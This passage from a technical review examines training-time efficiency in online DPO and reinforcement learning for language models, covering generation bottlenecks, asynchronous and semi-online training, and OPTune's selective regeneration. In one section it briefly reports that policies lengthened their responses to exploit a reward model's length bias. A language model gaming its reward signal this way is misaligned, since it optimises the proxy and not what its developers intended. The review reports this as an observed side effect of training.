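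Training on the same response is much faster because all its tokens already exist, so the model can process them together. Each read of the parameters is used for all 512 tokens. The arithmetic for a training update on that response would take about 0.07 seconds at the hardware's top speed.

Responses generated together also share each read. In *TAILROLL*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that when one copy of a model wrote 256 responses at once, each progressed at half the speed of a response written alone. The model therefore generated text about 128 times faster overall.

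Memory limits how many responses a GPU can generate at once. For each unfinished response, the GPU stores a key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all the tokens so far. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cache for a single reasoning response could grow from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes. When memory runs out, the system has to generate fewer responses at a time, or delete some caches and recompute them later.

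Running more copies of the model produces more responses at once but doesn't make any of them finish sooner. Splitting one copy across more GPUs can speed up a single response, but the GPUs must then exchange results for every token. Qin and colleagues report that using idle machines this way often helps little and can slow generation down.

Speculative decoding partly avoids the one-token limit. A method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the model checks all the guesses in one pass. The model keeps only the guesses that pass the check, and the distribution of its responses doesn't change. Qin and colleagues took their guesses from other responses to the same prompt, which made generation up to 1.3 times faster.

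### Waiting for the longest response

Responses in a batch differ greatly in length, and a strictly on-policy update has to wait for all of them. In one of Gholipour and colleagues' tests, which ran four copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, the median response took 5 seconds, but in one training step the longest took 94 seconds. Across their tests, the Huawei Ascend chips that generated responses were idle for 17% to 57% of the generation phase.

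A batch takes at least as long as its longest response, and at least as long as the total work divided by the number of copies of the model. In every workload that Gholipour and colleagues tested, the longest response set the higher minimum, and the median step finished within about 1.4% of it. Even a scheduler given the length of every response in advance finished within 0.2% of the ordinary scheduler's time, so sharing out the work better would have saved almost nothing.

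Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II*, give an upper bound that shows why extra hardware has diminishing returns:

$$T \le \frac{Q}{K}\,\mu + L$$

Here $Q$ is the number of responses, $K$ is the number the system can write at once, $\mu$ is the average time per response and $L$ is the longest time. Suppose a batch has 1,024 responses that take 20 seconds on average and at most 200. The bound is 520 seconds if the system can write 64 responses at once, and 220 seconds if it can write all 1,024. Increasing capacity 16 times therefore reduces the bound only by a factor of 2.4.

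Continuous batching reduces the waste by starting a new response as soon as another finishes. *Olmo 3* estimates that without it, up to 54% of the computing for generation would be wasted. But a strictly on-policy run eventually has no prompts left to start, because the next batch of responses must come from the updated policy. In *SortedRL* (2026), 80% of the 512 responses in a batch finished within 3,000 tokens, while the longest 5% could run up to the token limit. Qin and colleagues found that the last few long responses could take up nearly half of the generation phase.

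A low cap on response length reduces this problem. When Gholipour and colleagues capped responses to competition mathematics problems at 8,192 tokens, the 99th percentile was only 1.6 times the median, versus 37 times in the test above. Preference tuning for chat often uses even lower caps, so it probably loses less time to stragglers than training on long reasoning.

### Idle trainers and idle generators

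Successive updates can't run in parallel either. Each update needs responses from the policy that the previous update produced, so a developer can't generate the batches for a hundred updates at once. If separate GPUs handle generation and training, each group is idle while the other works.

Using the same GPUs for both jobs avoids some of this idle time, but software built for training is slow at generating. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that vLLM, a library built for generation, generated responses from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, a popular training library. Developers can switch between training and generation software on the same GPUs, but switching takes time and the generation software occupies memory that training could use.

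Asynchronous training, which accepts slightly outdated responses, lets generation and training run at the same time, but the training GPUs can still run out of data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the training GPUs for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model were idle about 75% of the time, even though the system was fully asynchronous. Generating a batch took about eight times as long as training on it.

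### How much of the time generation takes

In 2024, Chen and colleagues timed each part of an online DPO run. The run used eight A100 GPUs, a 7-billion-parameter policy and responses of up to 512 tokens. Generation took 71.8% of the time, scoring 0.1% and training 28.1%.

The closest recent comparison is an online DPO run in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025), which generated eight responses per prompt, each up to 2,048 tokens long. Generating and scoring the responses took 337 minutes, and training took 58 minutes. Most other recent measurements come from reinforcement learning for reasoning. The table includes results from *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), and Qin and colleagues.

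| Training run | Response length | Generation | Scoring | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, online DPO, 7B | Up to 512 tokens | 71.8% | 0.1% | 28.1% |
| *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, online DPO | Up to 2,048 tokens | 85%, including scoring | – | 15% |
| Gao and colleagues, tasks scored by a judge, 14B | Up to 16,000 tokens | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Gao and colleagues, code, 14B | Up to 16,000 tokens | 66% | 13% | 21% |
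| Qin and colleagues, Kimi K2 | Long reasoning | 87% | – | 10%, plus 3% for copying weights |
| He and colleagues, mathematics, 32B | Up to 16,000 tokens | 91% | 9%, including training | – |

He and colleagues found that generation took more than 95% of the time when they raised the limit to 32,000 tokens or more. But generation's share doesn't depend on length alone. Gholipour and colleagues measured 66% for the mathematics problems, where most responses were long, and 76% for a mixture of tasks whose median response was only 366 tokens. This is probably because training time grows with the total number of tokens, whereas generation time depends heavily on the longest response. A few very long responses can therefore raise generation's share more than many moderately long ones.

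Generation time also depends on the software. If generation in Chen and colleagues' run had been 12 times faster, it would have taken only 18% of the run's shortened total time.

The reported figure for scoring looks surprisingly low. The reward model was about the same size as the policy, and scoring a response takes one forward pass. A DPO update takes roughly four times as much arithmetic, since the policy needs a forward and a backward pass and the reference model needs a forward pass. Unless the training was very inefficient, scoring should have taken a few percent of the time. That would still be far less time than generation took, because a reward model processes a finished response all at once.

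GPU time also understates generation's share of the energy use. In the reinforcement learning stage for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, which doesn't write long reasoning, generation and training used the same number of GPU hours. Morrison and colleagues estimate that generation consumed 3,575 kilowatt-hours and training 768, because training GPUs draw less power while idle.

### How much time less generation can save

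If generation takes a share $g$ of the total time and a developer removes a fraction $c$ of it, the run becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - c\,g}$$

In Chen and colleagues' run, $g = 0.718$. Cutting generation by 30% gives $1/(1 - 0.3 \times 0.718) = 1.27$ times the speed, and cutting it by half gives 1.56 times. Chen and colleagues report the same speed-ups for generating responses to only some of the prompts. Switching to an existing dataset removes generation altogether, which gives at most 3.55 times the speed. This limit rises as generation takes a larger share of the time.

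| Share of time spent on generation | 30% less generation | 50% less | No generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.18× | 1.33× | 2.00× |
| 71.8% | 1.27× | 1.56× | 3.55× |
| 85% | 1.34× | 1.74× | 6.67× |
| 91% | 1.38× | 1.83× | 11.1× |

These figures assume that generating half as many responses takes half as long. That assumption is reasonable for Chen and colleagues, who generated responses to tens of thousands of prompts before each round of training. It can fail when a small batch must be generated before each update. If a developer drops half of the prompts at random, the prompt with the longest response has a 50% chance of remaining, and the batch may then take almost as long as before. The formula also assumes that generation and training alternate. When they overlap, faster generation saves time only until training becomes the slower of the two.

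### Tokens, labels and training steps

A method can be called efficient because it generates fewer tokens, needs fewer labels or takes fewer training steps. Reducing one of these often increases another.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing which response pairs to label in online DPO: random selection and active preference learning, which tries to label only the most informative pairs. To find those pairs, the active method generates a pool of candidate responses, estimates how uncertain the policy is about each prompt, and calculates the difference in implied reward within each pair. Both methods used the same number of labels and training steps. On an Nvidia H200 GPU, each cycle of collecting data and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. Even if active selection reached the same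 quality with half the labels and half the cycles, it would take about ten times as long.

Extra generation doesn't always add this much time. *QLPO* (2026) samples twice as many responses as its baseline but trains on only a selected subset. Across five models, its total training time ranged from 8% less than the baseline's to 16% more. Its responses became shorter during training, which offset some of the time needed to generate the additional samples.

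### What a label costs

The value of saving labels depends mostly on who or what provides them. Lambert describes a smaller contract for human preference data that costs about $500,000, with weekly batches delivered over six weeks. Developers often have to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems. Many teams new to RLHF avoid these costs by using AI feedback or a ready-made reward model.

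Prices per label are harder to find. A blog post, *The Economics of Alignment*, gives rough prices of $0.30 for a simple comparison by a non-expert to $0.67 for a more complex one. At those prices, labelling one pair for each of Chen and colleagues' 48,000 prompts would cost $14,400 to $32,160, and labelling each further round of fresh responses would cost the same.

A reward model can score the same pairs for a few dollars. Suppose it has 7 billion parameters and each prompt and response together come to 1,024 tokens. An A100 running at 40% of its top speed would score a pair in about 0.23 seconds, and all 48,000 in about three hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, that costs about $6, less than a two-thousandth of the price of human labels. Training the reward model still requires paying for human or AI judgements, but the developer can reuse the model for every round.

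Active selection could therefore be worth its cost when humans label the pairs but not when a reward model does. At an assumed $3 per hour for an H200, the extra 172 seconds per cycle in Oh and colleagues' experiment cost about $0.14. Saving one human label per cycle would more than cover that, whereas a reward model could score about a thousand pairs for the same money.

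## The case for slightly outdated responses

A developer can avoid much of the waiting in a strictly on-policy run by generating responses with a recent copy of the policy while the policy keeps training. The argument is that a few updates change a language model very little, so the updated policy could still plausibly generate those responses. Tang and colleagues' lightly shuffled run was early evidence for this view, since it did about as well as their online run.

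### Running generation and training side by side

The version of asynchronous training that Noukhovitch and colleagues tested uses one group of GPUs for generation and another for training, as follows:

1. The generator writes a first batch of responses with the starting policy.
2. The trainer updates the policy on that batch. Meanwhile, the generator writes the next batch with the copy it already has.
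3. When both have finished, the trainer sends the new parameters to the generator and receives the finished batch.
4. Both start again, so the trainer always works on responses from one version back.

The timeline below uses their timings for an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, with 21 seconds to generate a batch and 33 seconds to train on it. It ignores any delay in passing data between the two groups. Policy 0 is the starting model, and each update produces the next policy.

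| Update | Synchronous: generation | Synchronous: training | Asynchronous: generation | Asynchronous: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–21 s, policy 0 | 21–54 s | 0–21 s, policy 0 | 21–54 s |
| 2 | 54–75 s, policy 1 | 75–108 s | 21–42 s, policy 0 | 54–87 s |
| 3 | 108–129 s, policy 2 | 129–162 s | 54–75 s, policy 1 | 87–120 s |
| 4 | 162–183 s, policy 3 | 183–216 s | 87–108 s, policy 2 | 120–153 s |

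After the first update, the asynchronous run takes 33 seconds per update instead of 54, making it 1.64 times as fast. But every batch from the second onwards comes from a policy that is one update out of date.

Semi-online training allows a larger lag by refreshing the generating copy only once every $s$ training steps, where $s$ is the synchronisation interval. With $s = 10$, the copy can generate ten batches of responses at once. The first of the ten updates uses fresh responses, and the last uses responses that are nine updates old. Setting $s = 1$ gives online training, and never refreshing the copy ($s = \infty$) gives offline training on the starting model's responses.

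### How much staleness each loss tolerates

In 2024, Noukhovitch and colleagues measured the effect of lag on TL;DR summarisation. They had a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy generate between 1 and 64 batches of responses at a time, then trained it on those batches one by one. Each run had 256 updates, so a policy that generated 64 batches at a time did so only four times. In place of human judgement, they used a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model to relabel the original preference pairs and to compare the final summaries with human-written ones.

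With PPO, an interval of 2 did nearly as well as an interval of 1, and the win rate fell as the interval grew. But all the runs followed roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, and outdated responses only slowed the policy's progress along it. Longer training might therefore recover some of the lost win rate, though it would require more responses.

PPO performed best when every response was fresh, but its results got much worse with lag. The results of RLOO, a simpler algorithm that compares a response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, also got much worse. Online DPO kept much more of its performance and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at an interval of 64.

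One possible reason is that online DPO trains on two responses per prompt, while PPO trains on one. To check this, Noukhovitch and colleagues also generated two responses and fine-tuned the policy on the better one. This method's performance also fell with lag, so they suggest that DPO's robustness comes from contrasting a good response with a bad one. DPO also has an advantage in principle because its loss, unlike PPO's, needs no correction when an older policy generated the responses.

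The result for fine-tuning on the better response seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that data order hardly mattered for a loss of this kind. A difference in the data may explain the conflict. Tang and colleagues' shuffled record contained responses from late in a successful online run, which are worth imitating at any time, whereas a lagging generator can only supply responses from earlier, weaker policies.

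Larger policies tolerated more lag. With 410 million parameters, online DPO at intervals of 16 and 32 ended far from its best trade-off between win rate and divergence, while with 2.8 billion parameters even an interval of 64 ended close to the best one. A larger reward model reduced over-optimisation but didn't make the policy more robust to lag. Tang and colleagues had also found that larger policies lost less from training on shuffled data.

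### Measured speed-ups

Noukhovitch and colleagues then ran generation and training at the same time, so the model trained on responses it had generated one update earlier. They trained Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot on eight H100 GPUs, using one for generation and seven for training in both the simultaneous and sequential versions. They used GPT-4o to compare the chatbot's responses with human-written ones. They also trained Rho-1B, a small maths model, on grade-school word problems from GSM8K.

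| Task and method | Synchronous result | Asynchronous result | Synchronous time | Asynchronous time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, online DPO | 57.2% win rate | 57.2% win rate | 230 min | 142 min |
| Chatbot, PPO | 53.0% win rate | 52.6% win rate | 507 min | 446 min |
| GSM8K, online DPO | 52.2% correct | 52.6% correct | 218 min | 129 min |

Quality barely changed in any of the three comparisons. The time saved is less certain for the chatbot, because the paper's appendix gives 213 and 154 minutes for the online DPO runs, a saving of 28%, while the earlier figures give 38%. On GSM8K the saving was 41%.

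Overlapping the two jobs also slowed each one. Generating a batch for the chatbot took 26 seconds instead of 21, and training took 39 instead of 33. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the slowdown to delays in their Python software and the time needed to copy parameters between GPUs.

With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, asynchronous summarisation runs were about 25% faster than synchronous ones. This figure reflects both asynchrony and a change of generation software, because the synchronous version generated text with a slow training library, while the asynchronous version used vLLM.

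The generator was still idle for part of each step in those runs, so the researchers used that time to write four responses per prompt and trained on the best and the worst. The policy then reached the same win rate in half as many steps, which made training 2.5 times faster than the synchronous run, but its KL divergence from the SFT model was higher. When generation was slower than training, they trained on each batch up to three times. This raised the win rate of the two smaller policies for a given number of responses, but it also increased the KL divergence, which a lag of one update alone had not done.

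### From online to offline in steps

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* covers most of the range between offline and fully online training. Researchers at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO at several synchronisation intervals. The responses for the offline runs came from the starting version of the policy, so the gap between offline and online training reflects how outdated the responses were, not the use of other models' responses.

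For mathematics, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one and skipped problems that the model always or never solved. They also trained a model with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward for its prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of problems.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
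|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO ($s = \infty$) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s = 100$) | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s = 10$) | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO ($s = 1$) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing the copy every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing it at every step. On Math500, the standard errors are 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the differences among the online and semi-online runs could easily be noise. On AMC23, the errors are 4 to 7 points, too large to rank the methods.

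The size of the offline deficit is harder to interpret. The semi-online and online DPO runs also updated their reference model during training, while the offline run kept the original one. The offline policy was therefore more tightly tied to its starting point, which may explain some of the deficit. The researchers updated the reference model because, when they kept it fixed in online training on mathematics, responses became extremely short and the reward fell.

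For general instructions, the policy trained on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, picked the best and worst responses, and the reference model stayed fixed in all runs. The researchers tested intervals of 5 and 10, because 100 was too unstable with their settings. The results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and scores on Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by a model.

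| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s = 10$) | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s = 5$) | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

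Two column headings in the paper's main results table appear to be swapped. A later table, which repeats some of the GPT-4o scores, shows the correct order.

In seven of the eight comparisons, semi-online training kept at least 82% of online DPO's lead over offline DPO. The exception is Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where an interval of 10 kept only 39% of the lead, and the score's confidence interval doesn't overlap with online DPO's. An interval of 5 didn't cause this drop. Preference training may therefore tolerate less lag than mathematics training, but a single low score is weak evidence.

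These gains had side effects. Responses in the online and semi-online runs grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length, although the researchers chose checkpoints using a length-corrected reward. Online training on WildChat alone also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, but training on both kinds of task raised it to 57.3. The paper shows that semi-online training loses little quality, but it gives no training times, so it doesn't establish how much time the method saves.

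### How much lag a large system needs

Asynchronous training has since spread to much larger systems, and *Humanline* described it in 2025 as typical of RLHF. *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported results from a system that Meta used for Llama 3 models. A training step for the 8-billion-parameter model took 22.5 seconds in a synchronous system and 12.2 seconds in the asynchronous one, with each copy of the model split across the same number of GPUs. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the time fell from 636 to 60 seconds, but that 10.7-fold speed-up also depended on generating with lower numerical precision and splitting the model across fewer GPUs. The paper compared quality only on mathematics with the 8-billion-parameter model, and the two systems performed about equally.

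Lu and colleagues extended their bound on generation time to include training. Suppose each update needs $N$ responses, and $K$ workers share the generation and training. Let $\mu_{\text{gen}}$ and $\mu_{\text{train}}$ be the average times to generate one response and train on it, $L$ the longest generation time, and $\alpha$ the largest lag allowed, counted in updates. With the best division of workers between the two jobs,

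$$T_{\text{sync}} \le \frac{N}{K}(\mu_{\text{gen}} + \mu_{\text{train}}) + L, \qquad T_{\text{async}} \le \frac{N}{K}(\mu_{\text{gen}} + \mu_{\text{train}}) + \frac{L}{\alpha + 1}$$

With 1,024 responses, 256 workers, average times of 20 and 5 seconds, and a longest response of 200 seconds, the first term of both bounds is 100 seconds. The synchronous bound is 300 seconds. The asynchronous bound is 200 seconds with a lag of 1, 167 with a lag of 2 and 122 with a lag of 8, so most of the benefit comes from the first few steps of lag.

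In one of their set-ups, with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, allowing a lag of 1 increased throughput by 28% and a lag of 2 increased it by 64%. Longer lags did not increase it further. Across their tests, asynchronous training was up to 2.24 times as fast as synchronous training on tasks with checkable answers, and up to 2.72 times as fast when the model acted in simulated environments. On mathematics, models trained with lags of 2 and 8 performed about as well as synchronously trained ones.

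PipelineRL, another method from 2025, reduces the lag by sending new parameters to the generators as soon as an update finishes, even in the middle of a response. A single response may therefore contain text from several versions of the policy. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared this with generating enough responses for eight updates at once in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Both approaches reached similar final accuracy on mathematics, but PipelineRL reached it with less compute. The researchers chose a maximum lag of 8 updates as the best setting, although their appendix reports that 4 worked equally well.

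### Why long lags can make training collapse

In policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, a common correction for outdated responses is to weight each one by how much more likely the current policy is to write it than the older policy was:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

This ratio is a product over all the tokens in the response, so small changes accumulate. If the current policy makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more likely, the weight is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. A few responses can then dominate an update. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track this with the effective sample size:

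$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Eight responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If seven have a weight of 1 and the eighth has a weight of 20, the effective sample size drops to 1.8. The variance of the gradient is roughly inversely proportional to the effective sample size, so it more than quadruples.

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with a lag of 10 updates. Even with the importance weights capped at 8, the effective sample size collapsed, and accuracy then fell abruptly. They then lowered the learning rate whenever the effective sample size was small and subtracted from the rewards a baseline that minimises the gradient's variance. With these changes, the results were close to those of synchronous training or slightly better.

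| Task | Lag | Synchronous accuracy | Asynchronous accuracy | Synchronous GPU hours | Asynchronous GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

The AIME run used 60% fewer GPU hours, but part of that reduction came from stopping after 220 steps instead of 300. It used 45% fewer GPU hours per step. The method stayed stable at a lag of 128, although a lag of 10 was enough for the full speed-up.

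Other papers found different limits. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO got worse at a lag of 16 and collapsed at 32, while a corrected version at a lag of 16 scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for on-policy training. *COPC* (2026) reports gains that persist at a lag of 64, with training 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO. The limit depends on the loss, the correction and how much each update changes the policy, so no single number of updates applies in every case.

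Discarding the oldest responses is a simpler precaution, but it can distort the training data. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that long responses become more outdated than short ones while the model is still writing them. If harder problems need longer responses, a strict age limit removes a larger share of the responses to those problems.

### What carries over to preferences

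Most of this systems evidence comes from mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers, where a correct answer stays correct however much the policy changes. But a reward model can become less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on, and a faster run reaches that point sooner. So even if training on slightly outdated responses matches the accuracy of synchronous training on mathematics, chatbots trained in these two ways could still over-optimise at different rates.

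The explanation for collapse applies only partly to online DPO. Online DPO doesn't use the weights that Huang and colleagues studied, so those weights can't destabilise it. But outdated pairs can still expose it to the squeezing effect, because a rejected response may have become unlikely by the time the policy trains on it.

It is also unclear whether preferences themselves make long intervals unstable. In the Meta experiments, an interval of 100 worked for mathematics and failed for general instructions, but the two tasks had different settings. The runs on general instructions used a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.1 and a much smaller stabilising constant in the optimiser. The researchers found that raising this constant made DPO less likely to diverge. The runs on general instructions also used only 1,000 prompts, so 100 steps went through them about three times.

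Slightly outdated responses probably save less time in chat training than in reasoning training, since chat responses are usually shorter than reasoning traces. Lu and colleagues found that the most useful lag was one update for responses of up to 16,000 tokens and two for responses of up to 32,000. For a chatbot, a lag of one or two updates may therefore provide nearly all the available speed-up. The evidence on preference tuning is also strongest at these lags, but it comes from models of at most 8 billion parameters, and few of the comparisons include repeated training runs.

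### The work that remains

Asynchronous training reduces waiting time, but the model still generates as many tokens per update. Both runs in the timeline above generate and label four batches for four updates. In Lu and colleagues' bounds, the term for generating and training is the same with and without lag. GPU hours fall because the GPUs spend less time idle, and an idle GPU costs as much per hour as a busy one.

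Overlapping generation and training saves little time when one takes much longer than the other. If generation takes 90 seconds and training takes 10, each on its own GPUs, overlapping them reduces the time per update from 100 seconds to 90. To save more, a developer has to move GPUs from training to generation, as Khatri and colleagues did when they assigned 64 of their 80 GPUs to generation. Neither change reduces the total number of tokens, which can rise if outdated responses slow learning or the system discards those that are too old.

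Using slightly outdated responses doesn't reduce the amount of labelling either, but it gives a developer some freedom over when to do it. *CoRe* (2026) describes semi-online preference training for a model that rewrites video search queries. The reward model also serves live searches, so the developers score training responses in large batches when search traffic is low, with no change in the total number of reward calls.

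## Regenerating only low-reward prompts and weighting pairs by reward gap

Accepting outdated responses reduces waiting, but the model still generates just as many tokens. A developer can reduce that number by generating new responses to only some prompts and reusing old ones for the rest. OPTune (Chen et al., 2024) is the most direct version of this idea. Each round, it generates new responses only for the prompts whose current responses have the lowest rewards, on the reasoning that the policy has more room to improve on those prompts. It also changes the DPO loss to give more weight to pairs with a larger reward gap.

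### One round of selective generation

The first round covers every prompt, because the method needs rewards before it can rank anything. Each later round regenerates a fixed share of the prompts, written $\rho$:

1. Rank the prompts by the rewards of their current responses.
2. Sample two new responses from the current policy for each prompt in the lowest share $\rho$.
3. Keep the existing pairs for all other prompts.
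4. Score and label the new pairs.
5. Train the policy on the whole set of pairs, old and new, then return to step 1.

The table follows six invented prompts through one round with $\rho = 0.5$. It ranks each prompt by the reward of its preferred response.

| Prompt | Rewards before | Action | Rewards after | Next rank, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that √2 is irrational | −0.9, −1.4 | Regenerate | −0.5, −1.1 | 1 |
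| Fix a Python loop | 0.4, −0.6 | Regenerate | 2.3, −0.7 | 4 |
| Summarise a contract clause | 1.2, 0.3 | Regenerate | 1.0, 0.8 | 2 |
| Plan a week of meals | 2.0, 0.5 | Reuse | 2.0, 0.5 | 3 |
| Explain photosynthesis | 2.8, 1.9 | Reuse | 2.8, 1.9 | 5 |
| Write a wedding toast | 3.1, 2.9 | Reuse | 3.1, 2.9 | 6 |

The next round will regenerate responses to the proof, contract summary and meal plan prompts. The new contract summaries replace the old ones even though the best new one scores lower than the best old one. Responses to the proof prompt have barely improved, and regenerating them may use part of the budget in every round. The toast prompt may keep its first pair until training ends.

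The policy still trains on all six pairs, so the method reduces generation but not training. The reused pairs can also become very outdated. With 48,000 prompts and batches of 128, one pass through the data takes 375 updates, so a pair kept for one round is at least 375 updates old when the policy trains on it again. The longest finite interval in Meta's semi-online training experiments was 100 updates.

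OPTune also trains repeatedly on reused pairs, each time from a new starting point. Its reference model is the policy from the previous round, so every log-ratio starts each round at zero. If the first round widened the gap between a pair's two log-ratios to 4, the second round starts widening it again from zero. Over several rounds, OPTune can therefore widen the gap most on the pairs it doesn't regenerate.

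### The weighted loss

Ordinary DPO uses only the order of the two rewards. A pair with rewards of 2.3 and −0.7 and a pair with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 have the same kind of label, although the reward model separates the first pair far more clearly. Chen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by a weight that depends on the reward gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wDPO}} = -\,\sigma\big(\beta_2\,[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)]\big)\;\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)$$

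Here $h$ is the log-ratio relative to the policy at the start of the round, and $\beta_2$ controls how quickly the weight rises with the gap. The preferred response never has the lower reward, so the gap is at least zero and the weight lies between 0.5 and 1. A pair with a large gap can therefore count at most twice as much as a tie.

With $\beta_2 = 1$, the contract pair has a gap of 0.2 and a weight of $\sigma(0.2) = 0.55$. The Python pair has a gap of 3 and a weight of $\sigma(3) = 0.95$, so it counts 1.7 times as much. A much smaller or larger $\beta_2$ reduces this contrast. The weights are 0.50 and 0.57 with $\beta_2 = 0.1$, and 0.88 and 1.00 with $\beta_2 = 10$. Either way, the Python pair counts only 1.1 times as much. Chen and colleagues don't report the value they used.

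When $\beta_2 = 1$, the weight equals the Bradley-Terry probability that people would choose the preferred response. Zhang, Zhou and Cai used such probabilities differently, as soft labels that also give some credit to the other response:

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m), \qquad m = \beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$, that is, when $m$ equals the reward gap, so training on the contract pair should stop at $m = 0.2$. The weighted loss has no such stopping point because it keeps falling as $m$ grows. A small weight slows training on a near tie, but the policy can still end up treating a trivial difference as a large one.

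### Results with Zephyr-7B

Chen and colleagues started from the SFT version of Zephyr-7B and took their prompts from UltraChat, a synthetic conversation dataset. Both this policy and the reward model were built on Mistral-7B. After a shared first round that generated responses to every prompt, they ran three more rounds, regenerating responses to 30%, 50%, 70% or all of the prompts. For each share below 100%, they compared choosing the lowest-reward prompts with choosing prompts at random.

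The main measure was a win score, for which GPT-4 compared each model with Zephyr-7B-beta on 300 prompts. Regenerating responses to low-reward prompts gave higher scores than regenerating the same share chosen at random, and regenerating 50% or 70% gave scores similar to regenerating everything. With ordinary DPO, the 70% version matched or beat full regeneration in rounds 1 and 3 and was slightly behind in round 2. Training with the weighted loss reached a given win score sooner than training with ordinary DPO.

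A win score from 300 prompts is imprecise, with a standard error of about 5 points if four-fifths of the comparisons have a winner. Chen and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval and four standard benchmarks on the final models trained with the weighted loss. The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, the average of the four benchmarks, and the score on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark.

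| Prompts regenerated in each later round | AlpacaEval | Benchmark average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15.43 | 56.82 | 42.30 |
| Lowest-reward 70% | 16.45 | 57.65 | 42.53 |
| Random 70% | 15.39 | 57.27 | 42.15 |
| Lowest-reward 50% | 15.63 | 56.91 | 39.88 |
| Random 50% | 15.28 | 57.31 | 42.00 |

On AlpacaEval, the selected half beat the random half by 0.35 points, and the highest and lowest scores in the column differ by 1.17. At a win rate of 15%, the standard error is about 1.3 points. Comparing models on the same prompts reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but differences this small are still weak evidence. The paper also doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs.

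The random half beat the selected half on the benchmark average because the selected half scored 2.1 points lower on GSM8K. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and this difference could also be noise.

The more serious problem for OPTune is that regenerating a random half of the responses did about as well as regenerating all of them. It scored 15.28% on AlpacaEval, against 15.43% for full regeneration, and had a higher benchmark average. Chen and colleagues introduce their method by reporting that reusing a random half of the responses made instruction-following significantly worse in preliminary experiments. Their win scores support that claim, but the AlpacaEval and benchmark results don't. Because random reuse did no measurable harm on those tests, they can't be used to show that selection prevents harm.

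Eight student volunteers also compared responses from the model trained on the lowest-reward 70% with responses from two other models.

| Compared with | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full generation | 23.44% | 25.00% | 51.56% |
| Random 70% | 24.07% | 14.81% | 61.11% |

Chen and colleagues report 200 ratings for each comparison, but 200 ratings can't produce these percentages. The smallest numbers that fit are 64 ratings for the first comparison and 54 for the second. With those numbers, the selected model would have beaten the random one 13 times and lost 8 times. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 38% of the time, even if every rating were independent.

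The reported speed-ups of 1.27 times for the 70% version and 1.56 times for the 50% version apply only to the later rounds. Including the shared first round lowers them to about 1.19 and 1.37 times.

### Do low-reward prompts have more to gain?

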